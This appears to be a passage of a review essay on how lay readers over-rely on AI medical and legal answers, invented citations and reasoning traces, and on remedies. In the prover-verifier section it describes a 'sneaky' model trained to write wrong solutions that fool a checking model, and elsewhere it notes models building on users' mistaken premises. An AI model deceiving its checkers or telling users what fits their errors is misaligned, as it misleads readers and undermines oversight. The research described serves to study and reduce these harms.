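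The people the AI misled most also tended to need the most help. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they misjudged both of the photos that the AI misdiagnosed. Without the AI, these people had judged 65.8% of photos correctly, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. Some of this gap comes from the definition, because a person who is bad at judging moles is more likely to get both photos wrong even without listening to the AI.

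### Doctors as a contrast

In their study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, and wrong AI diagnoses barely changed their accuracy. The lead author explained the difference in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, saying that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while for someone with less experience the explanation may become part of the evidence.

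That is a sensible account, but the physicians' results support it only weakly. Their task was much harder, because they had to name the disease themselves from a photo. Without the AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would show no change in accuracy.

The better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians and deferred to the AI more. But even among physicians, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis and written explanation before making their own diagnosis than when they judged the photo first.

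Other studies of doctors are mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also got explanations. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, report both a benefit and a drawback for physicians. We can't infer much about patients from either result, because patients don't have medical training to help them judge an explanation that sounds reasonable.

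### Losing the right answer in conversation

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the question and participants judged the reply. Real patients also have to decide what to tell the chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found that a lot can go wrong at that stage, even when the model has enough medical knowledge to help.

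In one study, 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of medical problems, such as gallstones or a bleed around the brain. They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

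Given the full description, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. These users chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group, compared with 56.3% for the models alone.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 94.9% when they had the full description, partly because people left out important details. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the person never mentioned any further symptoms.

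An even larger loss came afterwards, because people often left the relevant condition out of their final answer. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that people listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better at picking out the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random. This suggests that people had trouble telling the models' good suggestions from the bad ones, though it doesn't directly measure how often they accepted wrong answers, since some of the conditions they listed may have been their own ideas.

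Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Each person saw only one reply, so the second could not have known that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite advice.

A few participants found ways to protect themselves. One held back some symptoms and later used them to test the conditions the model had suggested. Others noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it. But another participant explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

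Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results didn't predict which medical problems real people would find hard. This is another reason to be careful with studies that use AI models in place of human readers, such as the one by Zhu and colleagues.

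The experiment took place in 2024, and current models have more medical knowledge and their questions may be better. Bean and colleagues expected reasoning models to do better on medical tests, but didn't know whether ordinary users would benefit. Displayed reasoning could help if it revealed the model's assumptions. For example, if a summary of the reasoning described the headache as gradual, a person whose headache had started suddenly could correct it. But they would have to open the summary, notice the assumption and realize it mattered.

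## What happens when the wrong answer is about the law or cites an invented source?

Legal advice usually cites a source that readers can look up, such as an Act of Parliament or an earlier court case, so errors should be easier to catch than in medical advice. But few readers check, and a quick search can miss a false citation if the source is real but doesn't support the claim.

People also seem to like the way AI writes about the law. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed people in the UK short pieces of advice on traffic, planning and property law. Each person read 18, half from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and half from lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each one.

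| | People | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source labeled | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When people didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on lawyers' advice. The gap was small but unlikely to be due to chance in either experiment. When they knew the source, they showed no clear preference for either. In a third experiment, 110 people guessed who had written each piece. They ranked a lawyer's text as more lawyer-like than one of ChatGPT's 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

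Greater length can't explain the preference for ChatGPT's advice, which averaged 124 words compared with the lawyers' 170. ChatGPT used longer words and sentences, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken this complexity for quality. The three lawyers' personal styles may also have mattered. GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, so AI advice can evidently appeal to lay readers without extended reasoning.

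Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether the advice was accurate, so their ratings don't measure how often people would follow wrong advice. But two of the examples they print suggest that some of it was wrong. In one, a council has objected to the color and material of a homeowner's fence. ChatGPT recommends complying and cites section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, but that section covers planning obligations, such as a developer's promise to pay for local facilities. The lawyer explains that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that color and material matter only in special cases, such as conservation areas. A homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

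In the other example, someone asks about a ticket their father received under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". No UK Act has that name, but ChatGPT answers that the section bans unnecessary obstruction of the road. The lawyer works out that the ticket probably refers to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, whose section 5 covers something else. The model builds its answer on the user's mistaken idea of the law, which *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes as the most worrying outcome for people without lawyers.

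An insurer suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. This is only the insurer's account, but these ratings would lead us to expect this kind of harm.

### How a citation goes wrong

A court citation is easy to imitate. "995 F.2d 348", for example, means page 348 in volume 995 of the second series of the Federal Reporter, a collection of American court decisions. A language model has processed so many of these that it can write a new one in perfect form without looking anything up. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give an example in which that citation accompanies the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. The volume and page exist, but they lead to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

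Liu and colleagues used real court filings to sort false citations into types. The table shows four of these types and the minimum a reader would have to do to catch each one.

| What is wrong | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" | Search for it |
| The name and citation belong to different cases | *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, with a citation that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Look up the citation and compare the names |
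| The quotation isn't in the case | A sentence attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court case | Open the case and search its text |
| The case doesn't support the claim | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a point about defamation that it doesn't make | Read the case |

The remaining type is a wrong page number, which probably matters less to a lay reader. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, adds cases that a later court has overturned. Even a careful reading won't reveal that a case was overturned, so lawyers check databases called citators, which usually require a paid subscription.

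A non-expert can often catch an invented case, or a case name that doesn't match its citation, for free. CourtListener, a public archive of American court records, can check a citation against more than 18 million others. But a failed search doesn't prove that a case is fake. In the test set that Liu and colleagues built, 132 genuine citations returned nothing on CourtListener. An older AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged about two-thirds of these as false, and a worried litigant could easily make the same mistake. The search is more dependable in Canada, where one free database covers every court.

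Finding out whether a real case supports a claim is much harder. Court opinions are long and often set out an argument in detail before rejecting it. A lay reader who finds wording that matches the claim may not realize that the court disagreed with it.

This kind of error is also common. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. Of these, 933 include a real source cited for a point it doesn't support. A tenant who searched for the case cited in one of those filings would have found it, and might have trusted the argument more as a result.

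A reasoning trace could help with this or make it worse. The trace might include doubts about a case citation that the final answer leaves out, so only someone who read the trace would know to check it. But a trace could also go through the facts of an invented case in convincing detail.

### How often AI gets its legal sources wrong

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues in which early models hallucinated on between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of questions about federal court cases. Tools made for lawyers, which search a legal database before they answer, did better but still made errors. According to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*, Magesh and colleagues got false or misleading information from Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI on more than one query in six. About a third of the responses from Westlaw's tool contained a hallucination.

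Those figures cover legal errors in general, while Liu and colleagues counted only citations that didn't exist or carried the wrong name. They gave 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o and 6.57% for the newer GPT-5.1.

Even a low rate adds up over a long document. At 6.57%, a document with ten citations has about an even chance of containing at least one false one, compared with about 12% at GPT-4o's rate. This assumes each citation is independent, though a model that invents one case may be more likely to invent another. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to look up. But GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and current models may have quite different rates.

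Despite these errors, AI may not be worse than people at legal research. *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*, published by the American law firm DK Law, reports that ChatGPT scored 80% on a legal research test in October 2025, while lawyers scored 71% on the same questions.

Demir tested one way a model might cite a real case for the wrong point. The models read passages from court opinions and had to choose which of several holdings (rulings on a point of law) matched the cited case. In 1,670 of 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none". Six ordinary language models still chose a holding 38% to 86% of the time. They seem to pick the closest match when they should say nothing fits.

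The models were mostly small and cheap, and Demir kept their reasoning to a minimum. More reasoning might help, but AbstentionBench, an earlier study Demir cites, found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining to answer.

Letting a model search as well as reason solves only part of the problem. Hicks describes tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which models wrote legal briefs and some of the models could search real case law. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, or conceded points their client didn't need to give up. Looking up the case names would not reveal either mistake.

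Models that check other people's writing for errors also miss some and flag passages that are correct. Liu and colleagues planted false citations in excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents look for them. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were false. Claude Opus 4.8, in a different system, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged were false.

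A similar problem exists outside the law. According to The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026), Haus Research checked 1,826 citations that the AI search engine Perplexity gave for facts about technology companies. In 34.7% of cases, the page wouldn't open or contained none of the figures cited. The AI Downside is a website that collects examples of AI failures, so this result may not be typical. Some pages that wouldn't open may also have been genuine sources.

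Specialists don't always catch invented sources either. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) examined 111 million references in scientific papers and estimated that at least 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. The fake references were especially common in papers by small teams and early-career authors, and they tended to credit already prominent researchers, which could make them look more plausible to someone who knows the field.

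### Do citations make an answer more believable?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether people respond to the quality of a citation or just to its presence. Their 303 participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The citations led either to relevant web pages or to random pages the system had found for other people's questions.

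Including citations raised trust by about 0.39 points, and five citations were no more convincing than one. Making the citations random lowered trust by about 0.27 points. If both figures come from the same regression, as they seem to, people trusted an answer with random citations only about 0.13 points more than an answer with none. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the increase is tiny. At least one of their tests appears to treat each person's ten ratings as independent, which would make small differences look more certain than they are.

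Participants checked citations in less than 10% of the answers that had them (193 of 1,976), although they only had to move the mouse over a citation to see where it led. Doing so doesn't mean that they read the page. Participants trusted an answer less when they had checked its citations. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or started to doubt the answer when they saw an irrelevant address.

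*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence that false links increase trust as much as real ones. In a preregistered experiment, 4,927 American adults read answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Reference links made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them, and broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. The effect was larger among people with less education.

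In both experiments, only the citations were deliberately wrong, so neither measured whether a false citation makes people accept a false answer. In the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, real and relevant sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers. But the experiment by Li and Aral suggests that many readers treat a link as a sign of quality without checking the source. If so, an invented source would make readers more likely to accept an answer without helping them tell whether the answer is right.

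### What the courts have recorded

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, and filings that nobody questioned don't appear. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026.

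Most of the American cases involve people without lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on October 12. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The Decoder reports that plaintiffs without lawyers brought 16.8% of federal civil lawsuits in fiscal year 2025, up from about 11% in earlier years. The comparison is rough because the database also covers state courts and other kinds of cases.

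People without lawyers may use AI more, and they are less able to check its answers. Liu and colleagues point out that these people lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent a case. A tenant may therefore not know to check that a cited case exists, which is a routine step for a lawyer.

Courts often let these people off with a warning, but the mistake can still harm their case. In April 2026, according to Charlotin's database, an Iowa appeals court declined to consider issues raised by someone representing themselves because the person had given no valid legal authority. They had cited two invented cases and misrepresented a real one.

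New cases fell during 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the drop, and doesn't think there are many cases overall.

Some of the fall may be due to a delay in finding decisions. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). When Demir consulted it in autumn 2026, it listed 939 from before 2026. Charlotin must therefore have added more than 200 older decisions during the year, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

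### From a draft to a fine

In *Fletcher v. Experian*, which is fairly typical of cases involving lawyers, a Texas lawyer used generative AI to draft a reply brief for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Texas Lawbook reports that the court then ordered her to explain herself and listed 21 material errors in the brief. Several were repeated citations of the same two cases, so she could have caught a good share of the errors by looking up those two.

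She named two legal research services, Casetext and vLex, among her sources, but according to Vaquill the court didn't establish which tool produced the errors. On February 18, 2026, it fined her $2,500. Berg (2026), in *5th Circ. Sanctions Atty Over AI-Generated Errors In Brief*, reports that the judges rebuked her for failing to check the brief and for not being more forthcoming about her use of AI. They wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility.

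A Delaware case from November 2026 involved errors that were harder to see. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a lawyer who learned that some quotations in his filing didn't exist. He submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The cases were real, so he would have had to read them to correct the filing properly. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

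An invented case can mislead a lawyer even without a long argument to support it. In England, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent case that apparently came from an AI response to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

### Why the count can't measure the effect of reasoning

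The court records usually don't identify the AI tool, let alone what it displayed. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Even an entry that names ChatGPT doesn't record whether the model reasoned before answering or whether the lawyer read any of the reasoning. The records also lack a comparison group of people who received the same false citation without reasoning and decided whether to use it.

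Many of the people in the database may not have been persuaded by anything. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers said they hadn't had time to check. Someone who copies ten citations into a brief without looking at them would probably have done so whether or not the AI showed a reasoning trace.

The total also depends on how many people use AI and how closely judges and opposing lawyers look for mistakes. Both have probably changed since 2023, when a New York court sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely known case of this kind. The number of cases could rise because courts had become more alert or fall because the models had improved.

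Fewer cases in the database could also mean that the errors have become more convincing. Suppose that 100 filings in one quarter contain false citations and the courts notice 60 of them. If the next quarter also has 100 but the errors are subtler, the courts might notice only 40. The database would then show a third fewer cases, even though just as many filings contained false citations. If reasoning makes false citations more convincing to lawyers and judges as well as to lay readers, the most convincing ones are the least likely to appear in the database.

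## What helps readers rely on an answer only as far as it deserves?

How much to rely on an answer depends on the stakes as well as on the AI's accuracy. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains the reader *b* and acting on a wrong one costs *c*, compared with ignoring the answer. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, acting on it pays on average when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. The reader should therefore act only when

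$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

Calibrated deference means following an AI's answer only when it seems likely enough to be right, given what is at stake. When money was at stake in the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, the prize for a right answer equaled the penalty for a wrong one, so it made sense to follow the AI for anyone who thought it had more than a 50% chance of being right. The AI was nearly always wrong, but participants had no way to know that. Calibrated deference still leads to mistakes, though mistakes on questions like these do little harm.

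Questions about drug doses require a higher threshold. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether a feverish child can have more medicine. A correct "yes" helps the child sleep better, but a mistaken one could lead to an overdose. If the harm from a mistaken "yes" is 99 times as large as the benefit from a correct one, relying on the answer is worthwhile only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time is accurate enough for trivia but not for this question.

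The parent can also call a pharmacist. If the pharmacist is always right and *k* is the time and trouble of calling, then calling is better than acting at once whenever (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *k*. If *k* is 0.2, the parent should call unless the answer is more than 99.8% likely to be right. These values are invented, but when checking is easy and a mistake is serious, readers should check almost every answer before acting on it.

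### How much should a convincing explanation count?

An explanation should change the reader's estimate of *p* only if right answers get convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. In terms of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), the rule is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{share of right answers with a convincing explanation}}{\text{share of wrong answers with a convincing explanation}}$$

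Suppose an AI gets 80 answers in 100 right, and 90% of its explanations are convincing whether the answer is right or wrong. A reader will find 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones convincing, so a convincing answer still has an 80% chance of being right. If only 45% of the wrong answers had convincing explanations, the reader would find 9 wrong answers convincing instead of 18, and the chance would rise to 89%. To raise it from 80% to the parent's 99%, convincing explanations would have to be about 25 times as common for right answers as for wrong ones.

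Real explanations fall far short of that. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, readers found the reasoning trace helpful for 62% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. That ratio of 1.2 would raise an 80% chance that an answer is right to only 83%. A good remedy would increase the ratio, while one that only makes people more suspicious would lead them to reject more right answers as well as wrong ones.

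### Outside evidence and arguments on both sides

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested Wikipedia passages and explanations that argue both sides as remedies for overreliance. Eighty people, 16 in each of five groups, judged whether 20 tricky claims were true. An older version of ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly.

The table shows how often people reached the same verdict as ChatGPT. Only the groups that got its ordinary explanation saw the verdict. Discrimination (*d′*) and acceptance bias (*c*) come from the published accuracy figures. A more negative *c* means a stronger lean towards ChatGPT's verdict.

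| What people saw | Agreed when ChatGPT was right | Agreed when ChatGPT was wrong | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

All four kinds of help improved discrimination, but the groups were so small that the differences between the four could easily be due to chance. Readers' lean towards ChatGPT's verdict varied much more. Replacing the ordinary explanation with arguments on both sides removed most of the lean but left discrimination almost unchanged. Palod and colleagues' dual explanations seemed to do better, but their readers also saw the AI's answer.

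Across 100 claims, the two-sided version would lead people to accept about 5 fewer wrong verdicts but also to reject about 11 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong verdict does at least 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may be true for claims about medicines but probably isn't for trivia.

Two-sided explanations may also work less well with newer models. Readers often said that both sides supported the same answer, because ChatGPT sometimes didn't follow its instructions to argue for a false claim. A model that could argue any side fluently wouldn't give readers this clue. Even the older model sometimes made up evidence. Its argument for a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked him third in career wins, when he was fifth.

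People took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and 1.0 minute with the explanation. Adding the explanation to the passages saved no time. People who saw both agreed with 57% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, compared with 46% for those who saw only the passages, though that difference could be chance.

The passages were also unusually good evidence. The claims came from Wikipedia, and the ten passages contained everything needed to check them 81.5% of the time. A tenant searching the web for a rule about notice periods will often find less evidence, or a page about another country.

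### Saying "I'm not sure"

A few words of doubt can stop people from relying on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that only 4% of people relied on an answer that opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Small differences in wording mattered too, with 52% relying on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% on "I'm quite sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, so perhaps only 25 people judged each phrase, but the 40-point gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is hard to dismiss.

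People can make better decisions when an AI system expresses doubt. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less, followed fewer of its wrong answers and answered more accurately themselves. Impersonal wording, such as "there is uncertainty", had less effect.

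Whether this works in a real product depends on when the model expresses doubt. If it hedges equally often on right and wrong answers, readers can't use the hedges to tell them apart, and they discount right answers too. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities contained useful information that their explanations left out, so better-placed hedges should be possible. But models can also be confident in a wrong answer, as GPT-5 often was on the law school questions Cohen and colleagues used.

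More detailed displays of uncertainty don't necessarily help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw a single score for the whole answer, and a third saw the answer's uncertain words shaded red. The fourth saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

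None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more. The single score and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI. The diagram also made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to fix reasoning summaries by scoring each step, because people may rely on the scores instead of checking.

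The scores were often misleading. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the model's natural overconfidence, so a wrong answer could come with a reassuring score. The shading also reflected how probable the model rated its next word, not how likely the fact was to be true. A model may rate "drug" and "medicine" as equally probable, for example, yet assign a very high probability to an invented dose.

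### Making readers think first

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer, or while they wait for it. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at photos of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

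| Finding the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Thinking first cut overreliance by 16 percentage points, but overall accuracy hardly changed because people also rejected more right suggestions. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time, down from about 72%. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Still, people became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, because they rejected far more of the bad ones.

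Even with this help, people did much worse than people without an AI in the cases the AI got wrong. These mistakes were also easy to check, because the AI had overlooked an ingredient visible in the photo. But a patient who stops to think about whether two drugs interact may have no information to judge the answer by.

People also tended to do better when the AI was wrong if they liked and trusted the system less, which gives companies little reason to adopt such measures. Buçinca and colleagues warn that the benefits went mainly to people who enjoy mental effort. That was true when people had to choose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement. But at finding just the ingredient to remove, people who enjoy mental effort improved from 8% to 29% when the AI was wrong, and the others improved almost as much, from 9% to 26%.

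Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three more remedies, each added to having people think first. Their 400 participants answered two law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw ordinary advice, while others saw advice with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer removed so that they had to work it out from the argument.

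The table covers the law school questions and only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Type of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| With final answer removed | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

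Highlighting mostly made people more suspicious. They followed both wrong and right advice less often, and barely got better at telling the two apart. By contrast, Villavicencio and colleagues found that shading uncertain words made people agree more. Their participants didn't have to commit to an answer first, and the questions were about medical facts that few of them could work out.

Bo and colleagues tested three remedies on two tasks. Only the disclaimer, which began "Remember to verify this information" and took almost no time to read, significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed (p = 0.04), and it did so on only one task, not on the bean jars. If none of the remedies worked, at least one of the six comparisons would still look this good by chance about a fifth of the time. People may also stop noticing a message that appears under every answer.

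Removing the AI's final answer had the biggest drawbacks of any remedy. In the bean-jar task, people had to finish the AI's calculation themselves, and they spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to their first attempt. The share who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share for good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. People seem to have simply ignored the advice more often.

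People's own confidence did not protect them from relying on the advice too much or too little. On the law school questions, their confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than when they made the right choice.

### A button that checks the answer

A product could check answers for the reader. In the Penn State study described by McVerry, 477 people thought they were testing a new AI health assistant. They asked it one question and got wrong information. One answer claimed that ginger could treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some people saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to check the answer against evidence, some had to click the button before they could continue, and some had neither the icon nor the button.

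The warning icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked to check. Nearly half did so when they had the option, a much higher share than in the trivia experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, where most people never opened a source. Clicking a button takes less effort than reading a web page, and these participants knew they were testing something.

Because every answer was wrong, the study can't show whether the button helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A button that called every answer false would have worked just as well. The checker's effect on right answers depends on how often it wrongly flags them. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and the checker flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. In 100 answers, it will flag 8 wrong ones and 9 right ones. An answer it doesn't flag is then about 98% likely to be right, up from 90%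 but still below the parent's threshold of 99%.

This calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the chatbot's. If the same model does both jobs, it may make the same mistake twice, and the reader will trust a wrong answer more after checking it.

### Training models to write checkable answers

All these remedies require the reader to do something. Developers could instead train models to write answers whose mistakes are easier to see. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems.

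A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, is trained to predict which ones are correct. The prover is then trained in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores as convincing, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that score as convincing. The verifier next trains on solutions from both roles, so tricks that worked before are less likely to work again. After several rounds, a weaker reader should be able to confirm the helpful solutions easily, and wrong solutions should be hard to disguise.

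The researchers then had 75 contractors make about 16,000 judgments of the solutions, with at most 45 seconds for each solution and no scratch paper. When the prover had trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, as it solved the same problem in several ways. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging the prover's solutions from before that training.

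When the verifier was used, people judged the final helpful solutions about as accurately as the original ones, and faster than those from earlier rounds. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so rejecting everything would have been only 50% accurate. This is some of the best evidence that a remedy can protect readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones without giving them more work.

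The model gained only about half the accuracy it could have gained from training for right answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that it solved about 60% of the problems when it could have solved 80%. A reader who never checks answers would be better off with a model trained only for right answers.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, a "translator", rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, and it did so 99.8% of the time. Accuracy was 56.9%, close to the solver's 57.0%, while Kim and Lee's own version of the earlier method reached only 22.3%.

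But Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test the rewritten solutions on people. They observed that the solutions became shorter and more structured, but that doesn't necessarily make mistakes easier to find. Zhu and colleagues found that numbered steps and a more professional tone made wrong answers to math problems harder to catch.

The method also needs problems with known answers, and it may not work for facts. A small verifier can learn to detect that a solution multiplies by 5 where the problem gives 3, but it can't determine from the text whether a court case exists. Another concern is that the sneaky prover learns to write subtle mistakes. In a pilot study with ten judges, accuracy on its solutions fell over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because everyone saw the rounds in the same order over a month, so tiredness may explain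 the decline.

### Should products hide the reasoning or show it?

The case for hiding the AI's reasoning is that people who can't check an argument may still find it persuasive, as happened with post-hoc explanations in the trivia and skin cancer experiments. Readers who see only the answer at least know they haven't seen a reason to believe it.

Those experiments, however, tested arguments written to support an answer, and such arguments usually appear in the final answer even when a product hides the trace. Hiding the trace may therefore leave the persuasive arguments visible while removing expressions of doubt and any mention of a hint that swayed the model. In the small experiment by Palod and colleagues, raw traces also didn't increase acceptance of wrong answers.

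Summaries are much easier to read than traces and can still reveal what the model assumed about a patient's symptoms. However, a summary that leaves out false starts may read like a one-sided argument, as the tidy rewrites did in the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues. A summary required to include the model's main doubt and its assumptions might do better, but neither that experiment nor the one by Fernandes and colleagues tested one.

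Showing readers the full reasoning trace prevents another model from editing parts of it out. It also helps people other than the immediate reader. A tenant could take the trace to a legal adviser, who might notice that the model wasn't sure a case existed. Researchers and journalists could look for influences that the final answer doesn't mention.

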